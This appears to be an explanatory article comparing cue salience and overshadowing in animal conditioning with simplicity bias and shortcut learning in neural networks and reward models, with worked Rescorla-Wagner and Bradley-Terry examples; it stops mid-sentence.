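# Cue salience in animal learning and simplicity bias in neural networks as predictors of learned shortcuts

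## What are salience, simplicity bias and a learned shortcut?

Animals and artificial neural networks both learn to predict outcomes from signals, and often more than one signal would work. In animal learning, *salience* is how readily an animal notices a signal and learns about it. In machine learning, *simplicity bias* is the tendency of trained networks to learn simple functions or rely on easily computed features. Both may affect which of the available signals a learner uses.

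*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes rats that learned their way through a complex maze by smelling the paint on its walls. The rats had appeared to be telling apart subtle differences in the walls' colour, although a rat's retina supports crude colour vision at best. Once the experimenters controlled for odour, the apparent colour discrimination disappeared. The story is a good illustration but weak evidence, because its source is a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins, who told it to one of the paper's authors in the early 1990s and confirmed it by email in 2019.

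Comparative psychologists call this unintended cue learning. Geirhos and colleagues argue that neural networks do the same, which they call shortcut learning, and they built a toy example to show it. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but did no better than chance when the shapes were moved to other positions, because it had learned to use the object's location instead of its shape.

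At least three rules fit those training pictures perfectly: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons were smaller). The experimenters wanted shape, but nothing in the pictures favours it. For both the rats and the network, the training data fit several rules, and something about the learner determines which one it learns. A different learner may learn a different rule. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same filters at every position in an image, so it could not have used location here.

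### How an animal learns about a cue

In Pavlovian conditioning, an experimenter repeatedly presents a neutral stimulus, such as a tone, before an outcome that matters to the animal, such as food. After enough pairings, the tone alone makes the animal salivate. The tone is a *cue*, meaning any stimulus (or, for a network, any property of an input) that a learner can use to predict an outcome. Pearce and Bouton (2001), in *Theories of Associative Learning in Animals*, say that the strength of the response depends on a connection between the animal's internal representations of the cue and the outcome. The strength of that connection is the cue's *associative strength*, written V.

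Earlier theories let each cue gain strength on its own account. That stopped working in the late 1960s, as Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, recount. Leon Kamin found that animals learn little about a new cue if an old one already signals the outcome, and suspected that they learn about an outcome only so far as it surprises them. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into a formula, published in 1972:

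$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \, \beta \, (\lambda - \Sigma V)$$

- $\Delta V_i$ is the change in the associative strength of cue *i* on one trial.
- $\alpha_i$ is the salience of cue *i*, a learning rate between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a second learning rate between 0 and 1, which depends on the outcome.
- $\lambda$ is the most associative strength the outcome can support. A bigger outcome has a bigger $\lambda$.
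- $\Sigma V$ is the summed associative strength of all the cues present on that trial.

The part in brackets is the *prediction error*: the gap between what arrived and what all the cues together led the animal to expect.

Suppose a light with a salience of 0.4 and a tone with a salience of 0.1 come on together before food, with β = 0.5, λ = 1 and both strengths starting at zero. On the first trial the error is 1, so the light gains 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2 and the tone gains 0.05. Their summed strength is now 0.25, so the error falls to 0.75. On the second trial the light gains 0.15 and the tone gains 0.0375. Each gain by the light reduces the error, which makes the tone's later gains smaller. The resulting weak learning about the tone is called *overshadowing*.

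Kamin's own finding, known as blocking, comes out of the same arithmetic. If the light already has a strength of 1 when the tone joins it, the error is zero and the tone gains nothing, however loud it is. (So salience does not settle everything even within the model. What the animal learned earlier can override it.)

When two cues start at the same level, though, only α separates them, so its source matters. Siegel and Allan describe salience by its effect, which is that animals learn faster about the more salient cue, other things being equal. *A Review of the Empirical Laws of Basic Learning in Pavlovian Conditioning* (Escobar and Miller, 2004) lists physical properties that tend to make a cue salient. Intensity is the best known, and others include size, motion, contrast and change.

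A cue's physical properties only partly determine its salience. In a classic 1966 experiment that Escobar and Miller describe, Garcia and Koelling found that rats learned to avoid a flavour faster when an upset stomach followed it than when a shock did. For a cue made of light and sound, the result was the reverse. Which cue the rats learned about faster therefore depended on what it predicted. Experience matters too, since an animal that has met a cue many times with no consequence later learns about it slowly. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* (Gershman, 2015) points out that the 1972 rule cannot produce this effect, because with no outcome and no expectation there is no error, so nothing should change.

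### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A *reward model* is a neural network trained on preference judgements to score responses, and developers often use its scores to train another model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual recipe. Developers take an existing language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state into a single number, the score. They then show it pairs of responses to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the response that a person or another language model preferred. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) points out that the standard recipe keeps only the output at the final token (the last unit of text), so a whole response gets one score.

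The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and was still the training objective in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026). For a prompt *x* and two responses with scores *r*, the probability that the judge prefers the first is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

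Training adjusts the network to make the judge's actual choices probable, by minimising $-\log P$ for the response that won.

If the model scores two responses 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model gives the first response a 73% chance of winning. The loss is 0.31 if the first response wins and 1.31 if it loses. Adding 100 to both scores would change nothing, since only the difference enters the formula. When the first response wins, the gradient that widens the gap equals one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.27 at a gap of 1 but only 0.02 at a gap of 4. The model therefore learns little from a result it already predicts with confidence, much as an animal learns little from food it already expects.

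Now suppose that the winning response was correct and the losing one wrong, and that the winner was also 200 words longer. A model that awards one point for correctness and a model that ignores correctness but awards half a point per hundred words both produce a gap of 1 between the two responses. Both models have a loss of 0.31 on this comparison, so the loss doesn't distinguish them.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a preference label records which response won but not which quality made it win. If winning responses tend to be detailed or polite, training may increase the weight a reward model gives to detail and politeness on all prompts, even those where they are irrelevant. On mathematical tasks, where checking an answer requires computation, the paper predicts that the amount of detail in a solution will serve as a proxy for its correctness.

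Would more data fix this? Only if it is the right data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what Bradley-Terry training aims at. If the winning and losing responses to a prompt come from two independent distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$, a suitable score is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)}$$

A response that appears twice as often among winners as among losers gets a score of log 2, or about 0.69, whatever the reason. When the data do not fit the Bradley-Terry form, training finds the closest fit that the form allows. Either way, training fits the pattern of wins and losses in the data. If every wrong answer in the data is short, that pattern contains no information about long wrong answers, and even a perfect fit would not help to score them.

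### What counts as a shortcut, and as relying on one

An animal's acquired expectations of reward and a reward model's scores are both *learned evaluators*, meaning learned systems that assign value. The animal learns from receiving an amount of food, and λ sets the level at which its learning stops. A reward model learns from comparisons instead, and its scores have no fixed zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists reward models separately from value functions, which learn by regression to predict future reward and are more like the animal's expectations. Both kinds of evaluator can still come to value the wrong thing.

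A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the outcome in training but does not cause it, so relying on it fails when the correlation breaks. "Cause" is meant a little loosely here. In the maze, the experimenters meant to reward the rats for choosing by colour, and the smell came with the paint. In preference data, a feature is causal if it influenced the judge's choice. This definition is awkward to apply when judges really do like, say, long answers and the developers wish they didn't. Geirhos and colleagues concede that which solution counts as the intended one depends on the observer.

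*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) defines the shortcut differently in its experiments, as the feature that is easier to use and less predictive. This definition is convenient in a laboratory, but it can't be used to test whether ease of use predicts shortcuts, because it already requires a shortcut to be easier to use.

*Reliance* on a feature is how much a learner's output changes when only that feature changes. A learner may not rely on a shortcut that is present in its data, so reliance must be measured separately. For a reward model, the natural test is to rewrite a response so that it differs in one attribute and see how far the score moves. Changing only one attribute is difficult. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) treats the ideal rewrite as unattainable and uses language models to approximate it. *RATE* (2024) addresses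 the problem that a rewrite meant to change only a text's sentiment may also alter its grammar or tone. One check is to rewrite the text again, back to its original sentiment. If nothing else has changed, the score should return to its original value.

Some reliance may also be reasonable, because when two features are correlated and both carry information, the best possible classifier will use both to some degree. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract the reliance of an optimal classifier from that of the trained network, and call only the difference a bias.

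### Predictive, or merely easy

A learner could come to rely on one feature over others because of its predictivity or its availability. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the outcome or label in the training data. *Availability* is how easily a network can extract and use the feature, apart from how predictive it is. Salience is roughly the equivalent of availability for animals.

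Predictivity, or how often a feature goes with the label, does not fully determine which features a network uses. Networks sometimes rely on one of two equally predictive features, or even on the less predictive one. Hermann and colleagues introduced availability for this reason. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, measured both quantities on image datasets and found that the shortcut features had lower predictivity and higher availability than the features the network was meant to learn.

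A feature's availability is not fully separate from how well it predicts the label. The linear networks that Lim and colleagues analyse learn a feature faster when a larger share of the training examples cluster around it, but changing that share can also change how well the feature predicts the label. Availability in this sense depends on both the network and the dataset, just as the salience of a flavour depended on whether illness or shock followed.

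Geirhos and colleagues write that networks always learn the easiest possible solution, and add that nobody yet knows what makes a solution easy. Without an independent measure of ease, no result could disprove the first claim, because whatever the network learned would count as the easiest solution. Similarly, saying that an animal learned about a light because the light was more salient explains nothing if the only evidence of salience is that the animal learned about the light.

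Predicting a shortcut in advance also requires a list of candidate features. The maze experimenters could have measured the salience of every wall colour and still missed the answer, because paint odour was not on their list.

It also needs a measure taken before training. For an animal, this might be a physical property of the cue, or the animal's reaction to the cue before it is ever paired with reward. For a network that starts from a pre-trained model, it might be *extractability*, which is how few bits a small classifier needs to read the feature from that model. A quantity computed from the trained evaluator doesn't qualify, even if it correlates well with reliance.

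It also needs a ranking that could turn out wrong. For a reward model, someone would have to write down before training, for example, that length will matter more than politeness and politeness more than bullet points, then train the model and measure its reliance on each. The ranking should also be more accurate than one based on predictivity alone, which can be measured before training by counting how often the longer or politer response is preferred. If predictivity alone gives the right order, availability has added nothing. Length is the natural test case because reward models tend to overrate long responses, but the drawback is that this result is already well known.

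## When two cues predict the same reward, does the more salient one win?

In animals, the more salient cue often wins, most clearly when the other cue is very faint. Psychologists have tested this since the 1920s with dogs, rats, pigeons and fish, and more recently with people. Many of the experiments use a shock instead of a reward, because animals learn to fear a cue within a few trials and their fear is easy to measure.

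### How to test for overshadowing

To test whether a light overshadows a tone, an experimenter trains one group of animals with the light and tone together (a compound) and a control group with the tone alone. In both groups, the same outcome follows the cues the same number of times. The experimenter then presents the tone by itself to both groups. If the compound group responds less than the control group, the light has overshadowed the tone. To test whether the tone has also overshadowed the light, the experimenter needs a second control group trained with the light alone. Overshadowing is mutual if each cue reduces learning about the other, and one-way if only one does.

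Animals learn slowly about a faint tone even when no other cue competes with it. A weak response to the tone after compound training is therefore evidence of overshadowing only if it is weaker than the control group's response.

In his 1927 lecture *The analysing and synthesizing activity of the cerebral hemispheres*, Ivan Pavlov discussed what dogs learn when several stimuli arrive together. *Conditioning to the elements of a compound stimulus* (Theodor, 1965) describes the experiments behind his conclusions. Palladin applied a touch and a cold stimulus together, then acid, which makes a dog salivate. Afterwards the touch alone produced salivation, but the cold alone did not. Zeliony presented a tone with three lights before food, and later only the tone produced salivation by itself. Cold and light could each become effective cues when trained separately, so the dogs could sense them and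 learn about them.

Pavlov attributed the effect to differences in the cues' strength. When two tones were trained together, both came to make a dog salivate about equally if they were equally loud, but only the louder one did if their loudness differed. Theodor points out that Pavlov never compared animals trained on a compound with animals trained on a single cue, so nobody could tell whether the two equal tones had each reduced learning about the other.

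The weaker cue must also have contributed something. When Palladin stopped reinforcing the stronger cue on its own but kept reinforcing the compound, the stronger cue lost its effect while the compound kept its own.

The dog experiments had a more serious problem. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, noticed from summaries of the Russian records that at least some of the dogs had already learned about the stronger stimulus in earlier experiments. They might therefore have failed to learn about the weaker one because of blocking, in which an old cue prevents learning about a new one. So Kamin repeated the experiment with rats that had no such history.

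### Kamin's light and noise

Hungry rats pressed a bar for food. Four times in each two-hour session, a cue came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second shock. As the rats learned to fear the cue, they stopped pressing while it was on. Kamin measured this with a suppression ratio, the number of presses during the cue divided by the total presses during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the cue made no difference and 0 means the rat stopped pressing altogether, so lower ratios mean stronger learning.

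The light was always the same, but the noise was either 80 or 50 decibels. After compound training, separate groups were presented with either the light alone or the noise alone.

| Compound in training | Shock | Ratio to light | Ratio to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light and 80 dB noise, 16 trials | 1 mA | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Light and 50 dB noise, 8 trials | 1 mA | 0.03 | 0.42 |
| Light and either noise | 4 mA | close to 0 | close to 0 |

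With the ordinary 1 mA shock, the light almost completely overshadowed the quiet noise. Kamin then trained some of these rats with the quiet noise alone, and they learned about it no faster than rats that had never heard it, despite their eight earlier trials with the noise and the shock. The noise did not reduce learning about the light.

Kamin's clearest result comes from the quiet noise, which was near the limit of what the rats could easily pick out. Theodor, who used the same noise levels in Kamin's laboratory, measured the background noise at about 62 decibels with the ventilation fans running, but adds that the noise cue was still distinguishable from the fans.

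With the loud noise, the rats learned about both cues, and Kamin treated this as a case without overshadowing. But the light may have reduced learning about the loud noise too. Rats that learned with the 80 dB noise alone had a median ratio of 0.02 by their sixteenth trial, against 0.25 for rats that learned with the noise and light together. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments, one from training and the other from a test.

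Theodor concluded that two cues usually add up, and that overshadowing occurs only when animals learn about one of them much more slowly than the other. Kamin's learning curves are consistent with this. Rats learned faster with the light and the loud noise together than with either alone, but adding the quiet noise to the light made no difference. Clark Hull, whose learning theory held that cues in a compound add up, had reached the same general rule in the 1940s from students' skin responses to a light and a vibration. In Hull's figures, Theodor later found a group of eight students who, after training on the compound, responded no more to both stimuli than to the vibration alone. Hull had attributed such cases to small samples.

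Kamin also concluded that the learning speeds of separate groups, each trained on one cue, predict whether overshadowing will occur when the cues are trained in compound. The light-only group had stopped pressing almost entirely by the fifth trial, before the group with the quiet noise had learned much. Making this prediction requires no compound training, but it does require training other rats on each cue first.

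### Why the weaker cue loses

Kamin thought overshadowing occurs because the rats learn about the light first, and the light then blocks learning about the noise, even though the experimenter hasn't trained them on the light alone beforehand.

Kamin tested the idea with the stronger shock. A 4 mA shock makes rats learn quickly about every cue, so they don't have time to learn much more about one than the other. The overshadowing vanished, as the table shows, even though the lights and noises were unchanged. This counts against the simpler theory that rats don't notice a quiet noise when a light is on.

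The result could also be a floor effect, though, because a suppression ratio cannot fall below zero. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, a bigger shock supports more total associative strength, so even a small share might stop a rat from pressing. The light could then have overshadowed the noise as much as before without a visible effect on the ratios.

One-trial experiments are also hard to explain as a race between cues. Under the 1972 formula, two new cues can't compete on their first trial, because neither has any strength to reduce the prediction error. A tone would therefore gain as much strength on that trial when presented with a light as it would alone. Sosa and Treviño (2026), in *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability*, describe three experiments by James and Wagner in which rats received a compound of two cues and a shock once. When tested afterwards, each cue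 alone suppressed the rats' licking less than the compound did.

That may not be competition. Animals often respond less when a test differs in any way from training, an effect called generalization decrement. A rat that has only ever heard a noise together with a light may respond weakly to the noise alone simply because the situation is new. Hull had explained Pavlov's overshadowing in much this way. Kamin objected that such an effect should appear only at the test, whereas the quiet noise had already failed to speed up learning during training. I find no similar objection for the one-trial experiments, so generalization decrement remains a plausible explanation of their results.

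The 1972 formula also implies that two equally salient cues should overshadow each other, since each takes part of the strength that the other would have gained alone. According to Sosa and Treviño, experimenters have found this mutual overshadowing between cues of low salience but not between cues of high salience. So relative salience alone does not determine how much an animal learns about each cue.

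The effect also occurs with cues other than lights and noises. In *A Category-Overshadowing Effect in Pigeons*, Soto and Wasserman found a version of it in pigeons that sorted natural objects into categories. A model that learns from prediction errors had predicted this version before anyone observed it.

### When the salient cue is the less reliable one

In all of these experiments, both cues came before the outcome equally often. Shortcuts are more troubling when the salient cue sometimes fails and a less salient but fully reliable cue is also available.

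The 1972 formula makes a definite prediction for the light and tone from the earlier example, with saliences of 0.4 and 0.1, when two kinds of trial alternate. In one, the light and tone come on together and food follows. In the other, the light comes on alone and no food follows. The tone perfectly predicts food, while food follows the light only half the time. β is again 0.5, and λ is 1 with food and 0 without.

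The first food trial goes as before, with the light gaining 0.2 and the tone 0.05. On the next trial the light leads the animal to expect 0.2 and nothing arrives, so the error is −0.2 and the light loses 0.04. Repeating the calculation gives these strengths:

| Pairs of trials | Light (salient, unreliable) | Tone (dull, reliable) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 6 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| 13 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
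| 100 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

The light leads after each of the first twelve pairs, and the tone leads from the thirteenth onward. The exact figures depend on the saliences, but the tone eventually wins as long as its own salience is above zero. In this model, the more salient cue leads early and the more predictive one later overtakes it, so an experimenter who stopped after six pairs would report the opposite of one who stopped after a hundred. The light loses only because it sometimes appears without food. If every trial had both cues and food, the light would keep its lead permanently.

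Hall, Mackintosh, Goodall and Dal Martello (1977) address a closely related question in animals in *Loss of control by a less valid or by a less salient stimulus*. They start from the observation that a weakly salient or unreliable cue can gain considerable control over an animal's behaviour if it is the only signal available. It may fail to do so when the outcome occurs only in the presence of a second cue that is more salient or more reliable. An unreliable cue can even lose control it already had when a more reliable cue is added.

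Their own experiments tested whether a dull cue would lose control of behavior in the same way. Pigeons in two experiments and rats in a third first learned that the outcome consistently followed the dull cue alone. The animals then received the outcome only when the dull cue appeared with a more salient one. As expected, the dull cue lost control of their behavior.

This is a stronger effect than ordinary overshadowing, because the less salient cue was trained first and had always been followed by reward. The 1972 formula, applied to the rewarded trials alone, does not predict it, since an established cue leaves no prediction error and neither cue's strength should change. Kamin's results also suggest that an established cue is somewhat protected, because rats that had first learned about a weak cue then learned less than usual about a strong one. The two findings are compatible because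 Kamin tested the added cue, while the 1977 experiments tested the old one. A salient added cue could gain less strength than it normally would and still weaken the response to the old cue.

The 1977 experiments show that salience and reliability can each produce the same kind of loss. They did not test a salient but unreliable cue against a dull but reliable one, so they don't show which would win, or after how many trials.

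Bowers and Timberlake (2017), in *Do rats learn conditional independence?*, found that rats track how well a cue predicts food even when another cue makes it redundant. They gave rats an early cue and a later one, and food followed the later cue half the time. Food followed the early cue 25% of the time for one group and 75% for the other. Because food never arrived without the later cue, the rats could have ignored how often it followed the early cue. They still responded to the early cue in line with how often food had followed it, though the experiment did not vary salience.

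Rats can also pick up on predictive information very fast. Kamin gave two groups 16 trials of noise followed by shock, then stopped the shocks. One group continued with the noise alone, while the other now had a light along with it. On the second trial without shock, the noise-only group still had a ratio of 0.02, but the group with the light had already reached 0.31. One trial had been enough for the light to start signalling safety. (This was an easy case, because the informative cue was also a salient one.)

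A cue's salience may change over long training. Sosa and Treviño argue that animals come to pay less attention to poor predictors, even physically intense ones, and more to good predictors. If so, a bright but unreliable light would lose its advantage faster than in the calculation, which holds salience fixed. But they also describe experiments by Pearson and colleagues in which uncertainty attracted attention. People looked more often at a distractor that sometimes signalled a reward and sometimes nothing than at one that signalled steadier rewards, even when the steadier one's average reward was larger. Looking at a cue is not the same as learning to depend on it, but these results make it unsafe to assume that unreliable cues lose attention.

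Predictivity matters to animals, and a more reliable cue can take control from a less reliable one. The twelve-pair lead in the calculation is only a prediction of the formula. These experiments don't show how long a real animal would stay with the salient cue.

### When overshadowing does not appear

Overshadowing also fails to appear in some experiments where theory predicts it. *Modeling Spatial and Temporal Contiguities in the Overshadowing Effect of Learning* (Amirali, 2025) describes 2022 experiments by Herrera and colleagues in which people learned either which cues predicted an outcome or how to find a goal using landmarks. Overshadowing appeared when the cues were close to the outcome or the goal, but disappeared when the researchers delayed the outcome or moved the landmarks further from the goal.

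The 1972 formula has no term for time or distance, so it can't explain this without an added assumption. If a delay changed the learning rates, that should slow learning but not eliminate the competition between the cues.

Amirali reanalysed the data and found overshadowing in 64% of people when the outcome followed immediately and in 29% when it came three seconds later. But the criterion was loose, because it counted anyone who responded more to a compound than to a single cue, which people might do simply because two cues are stronger than one.

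Amirali also trained a classifier to predict which people would show overshadowing. It was right 94.4% of the time on the landmark tasks, but only people in the close-landmark groups could be labelled as overshadowed, and the classifier received closeness as an input, so closeness was bound to help it predict the labels. Always guessing "no overshadowing" would also have scored 86%, because 62 of the 72 test cases were negative. When Amirali instead labelled people by whether their test score fell below the median, accuracy dropped to 61.1%, and closeness accounted for only 7.8% of the total input importance. The case for closeness therefore rests mainly on Herrera and colleagues' original comparisons.

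Instructions also affect overshadowing in people. Amirali reports that Schmidt and De Houwer, using the same stimuli throughout, found overshadowing in 2019 only when they told participants to learn how the cues and outcomes were related. Some human overshadowing may therefore come from deliberate reasoning about causes rather than the gradual competition that the formula describes. This is a reason to be cautious about applying human results to rats, or rat results to people.

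A second cue can even improve learning. Alcalá and colleagues (2023) reported a task in which an action produced an outcome after a short or long gap. A signal during the gap impaired learning when the gap was short, as overshadowing would suggest, but improved it when the gap was long. Amirali, following earlier researchers, places impairment and improvement at opposite ends of a continuum, with a wide middle region where extra cues make no difference.

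Amirali also cites 15 failed experiments by Maes and colleagues as failures of cue competition. Sosa and Treviño make clear that these were attempts to reproduce blocking, so they provide little direct evidence about overshadowing. They would be more relevant if Kamin was right that overshadowing is really a form of blocking.

### When two cues work worse than one

A recent experiment produced a result that the 1972 formula rules out. In *Extremely low frequency magnetic field distracts zebrafish from a visual cognitive task* (Ziegenbalg, Güntürkün and Winklhofer, 2025), zebrafish had ten seconds after a green light came on to swim over a hurdle into the other half of the tank. Fish that stayed put received weak electric pulses. For some fish, a slowly oscillating magnetic field came on with the light. Zebrafish can sense magnetic fields, and the field predicted the pulses as reliably as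 the light did.

Five of the six fish trained with the light alone learned the task, as did three of the five trained with the light and a weak magnetic field (0.015 millitesla) and all five trained with the light and a stronger field (0.06 millitesla). The researchers then tested the eight fish that had learned with both cues, sometimes presenting only the light or only the field. All eight responded to the light. Seven crossed the hurdle no more often during the field alone than between trials. The eighth crossed in 4 of 16 field-only trials, which was statistically more than its usual rate, but it showed no distinct response.

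Ziegenbalg and colleagues conclude that the light completely overshadowed the magnetic field, but this is less certain because no control group trained with the field alone. An earlier study found that zebrafish learn to avoid shock less well with a magnetic cue than with a visual one. Perhaps these fish would have learned nothing about the field in this task even without the light.

Surprisingly, the five fish trained with the stronger field responded to the light alone in an estimated 92.3% of trials, but to the light and field together in only 82.5%. Under the Rescorla-Wagner model, the response to both cues should be at least as high as the response to the light, because it depends on their summed associative strength. The field could lower that sum only if its own strength were negative, and the training should not have made it negative, since the field never appeared without the light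 and never signalled safety.

The fish with the stronger field also learned more slowly, taking 10.6 sessions on average compared with 6.9 for the fish with the light alone. Kamin's rats, by contrast, learned faster when a loud noise accompanied the light. Ziegenbalg and colleagues suggest that the field distracted the fish, so they sometimes missed the light, and the formula has no term for distraction. The result comes from five fish, and the difference in learning speed barely reached statistical significance, so it is a reason to doubt the formula in one unusual setting but not a general refutation.

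This result makes reliance harder to measure. Adding the stronger field to the light lowered the response by about ten percentage points, which counts as some reliance on the field, but the field alone produced no avoidance response in these fish. An experimenter who tested the field only by itself would conclude that it had no influence, while one who tested it only with the light might mistake a distraction for something the fish had learned.

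## Can salience be measured before the animal is trained?

Researchers can partly measure a cue's salience before they train the animal. They can use several measures, and the most promising is the size of the brain's response to the cue. But salience also depends on which outcome follows the cue and on what the animal has already learned, so one measurement won't rank cues correctly for every task.

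An explanation based on salience is circular if the only evidence of salience is which cue the animal learned more about. If Kamin's rats had learned more about the quiet noise than about the light, psychologists could have called the noise more salient.

The usual way of measuring salience has this problem. *Cortical recruitment determines learning dynamics and strategy* (Ceballo, Bourg and colleagues, 2019) describes the classic method, which is to train an animal on two cues together, test each cue alone, and count the one with the stronger response as more salient. Researchers also estimate α by adjusting it until the 1972 formula fits an animal's learning curve. Both methods need results from an animal that has already been trained.

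A value obtained this way can still give us a testable prediction about a different experiment. If a light beats a tone and the tone beats a touch, the light should also beat the touch under the same conditions. But a ranking chosen after seeing the result can't predict that result. Sosa and Treviño describe a case that comes close to this. After Maes and colleagues failed 15 times to reproduce blocking, Soto suggested that this was partly because tones are inherently more salient than lights to rodents. Yet Kamin's light easily beat a quiet noise. A general claim about tones and lights predicts very little unless it specifies how loud and how bright they are.

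### Intensity, detectability and orienting

An experimenter can measure a cue's physical intensity before training. Within a single sense, intensity is a fairly good measure of salience, as the experiments with louder and quieter sounds showed. But there is no common scale for comparing the intensity of a sound with that of a light. Physical measurements alone can't determine α because, as Pearce and Hall (1980) point out in *A Model for Pavlovian Learning*, the relation between a cue's intensity and how fast an animal learns about it depends on the animal's sensory system.

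Ceballo and colleagues found that even within one sense, intensity can fail to predict how quickly animals learn about a cue. Mice learned at different speeds about three complex sounds, A, B and C, though each lasted 70 milliseconds and averaged 73 decibels.

Ceballo and colleagues tested whether mice heard some of the sounds better than others. They trained six mice to lick a spout for water after any of the three sounds, then turned the volume down. The mice missed more sounds as the volume fell, but the three sounds did not differ significantly, though a sample of six mice could hide a small difference. A simple classifier could also easily tell the sounds apart from the activity of the mice's neurons on single trials. An animal can't learn about a cue it doesn't detect, but detectability did not explain why these clearly audible sounds differed.

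Another drawback of discriminability is that it describes a pair of cues rather than a single cue. A green light may be easy to tell from a red one but hard to tell from a slightly bluer green. *Discrimination learning with variable stimulus 'salience'* (Treviño, Aguilar-Garnica and colleagues, 2011) modifies the 1972 formula so that salience varies with the similarity between stimuli. In the paper's simulations, the same stimuli produced different learning curves depending on whether salience rose or fell during training.

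Sosa and Treviño describe later experiments that tested whether the order of training matters in mice. The mice swam through a Y-shaped maze towards a cue that marked a hidden platform. One group began with easy pairs of cues and moved to hard ones, while the other began with the hard pairs. On the hardest pairs, the easy-first group chose correctly more often than chance, and the hard-first group did not. This comparison is uneven, because the hard-first group met those pairs before it had learned anything. However, the hard-first group reached a higher peak performance, even though both groups had seen the same pairs by the end.

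Another approach is to watch how an untrained animal reacts to a cue. In experiments by Kaye and Pearce, untrained rats reared up or touched a light bulb when it came on. The reaction faded when the light kept coming on with no consequence, as one would expect if the reaction reflected salience. But Holland found that sounds made untrained rats startle or jerk their heads instead. These reactions are also hard to compare across senses, because there is no obvious way to decide how many head jerks equal one rearing.

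### How fast animals learn about the cue alone

Kamin measured how quickly separate groups of animals learned about each cue alone. This method avoids the circularity because the cues do not compete during the measurement. It also puts lights and sounds on the same scale, the number of trials an animal needs to learn.

Sosa and Treviño suggest a stricter version in which each animal gets only one pairing of cue and outcome. After that pairing, experience may have changed the cue's salience. A single response is a noisy measurement, though, so the method would need many animals.

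Learning speed has predicted overshadowing less well in people than in Kamin's rats. Alcalá, Prados and Urcelay (2023), in *Category Relevance Attenuates Overshadowing in Human Predictive Learning*, asked people to imagine a machine that gives electric shocks and to learn which warning signs predicted a shock. Each sign was a coloured square, a black Chinese character, or a character on top of a square. None of the participants knew Chinese, and the researchers correctly expected colours to be easier to learn. By the end of training, people predicted the shock less reliably from a character alone than from a colour alone.

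Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how likely each sign was to lead to a shock. The measure of overshadowing was how much lower they rated a cue from a compound than a similar cue that had appeared alone. In the 99 people analysed, the average drop was 14.5 points for colours and 16.3 for characters. The easier cue lost less, as the 1972 formula predicts, but the difference is tiny compared with the spread between people (standard deviations of 33 and 37.5 points).

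The result depended on viewing time. When people saw each sign for one second, the characters were overshadowed but the colours were not reliably overshadowed, as expected if the colours were more salient. At three seconds the pattern reversed for the signs that led to shock, and at nine seconds both kinds of cue were overshadowed. Each group had only 32 to 35 people, so the reversal may be noise.

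Alcalá and colleagues conclude that relative salience had no clear effect on the amount of overshadowing. But their colours were only slightly easier to learn than their characters, whereas Kamin's rats learned about the light far faster than about the quiet noise. Learning speed may therefore predict which cue will overshadow the other mainly when the difference in speed is large.

### The size of the neural response

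Ceballo and colleagues tested the idea that a cue is salient when it makes many neurons fire strongly. The reasoning is that synapses change more when their input neurons are more active, so a cue that produces more activity should form associations faster. The researchers called the amount of activity a cue produces in the cortex its cortical recruitment.

The researchers first measured recruitment in six awake mice that were only listening, using a fluorescent indicator to record 15,511 neurons in the auditory cortex. Sound A produced at most half as much activity as B or C and activated about 18% of the neurons, compared with 24% for B and 25% for C. Two other comparisons also distinguished recruitment from physical energy. A noise that grew louder produced more activity at its start than the same noise played in reverse, and a noise whose volume pulsed once a second produced more than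 one that pulsed 20 times a second.

The researchers then tested learning by giving mice water if they licked after one sound (the go sound) and a time-out if they licked after another (the no-go sound). Mice quickly learned to lick after the go sound but were slower to learn to hold back after the no-go sound, so the speed of learning depended mostly on the no-go sound. For each of five pairs of sounds, the researchers trained one group of mice with the stronger-recruiting sound as the no-go sound and another group with the roles swapped.

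In all five pairs (72 mice), the main phase of learning, from 20% to 80% of a mouse's best performance, took longer when the no-go sound recruited less activity. Recruitment had no consistent effect on the delay before performance began to rise, which varied widely between mice.

Some other property of the sounds might explain this. Ceballo and colleagues estimate a probability of about 3% that an unrelated property would match all five results by chance. This treats the pairs as independent, which they aren't quite, because three of them are drawn from the same three sounds, A, B and C. A random ranking of three sounds matches a given order one time in six, and each of the other two pairs matches half the time, so the probability is 1/24, or about 4%. Either way, the evidence is a correlation across a handful of sounds.

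The researchers set the size of the neural response themselves. They used mice whose cortical neurons fire under blue light, and projected patterns of two light spots onto the auditory cortex through a small window in the skull. The go and no-go patterns shared one spot and differed in the other. For some mice, the spot unique to the go pattern was 720 micrometres wide and the other spots were 360. For the rest, the spot unique to the no-go pattern was the large one. A large spot activated about 2.5 times as many neurons as a small one.

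The 1972 formula makes a clear prediction about the shared spot. Let λ be 1 for water and −1 for a time-out. After full training, the shared and go spots must add up to 1, and the shared and no-go spots to −1. Many combinations of strengths would satisfy both conditions, and salience determines which one the animal reaches. Since every strength starts at zero and grows in proportion to its salience, the result is

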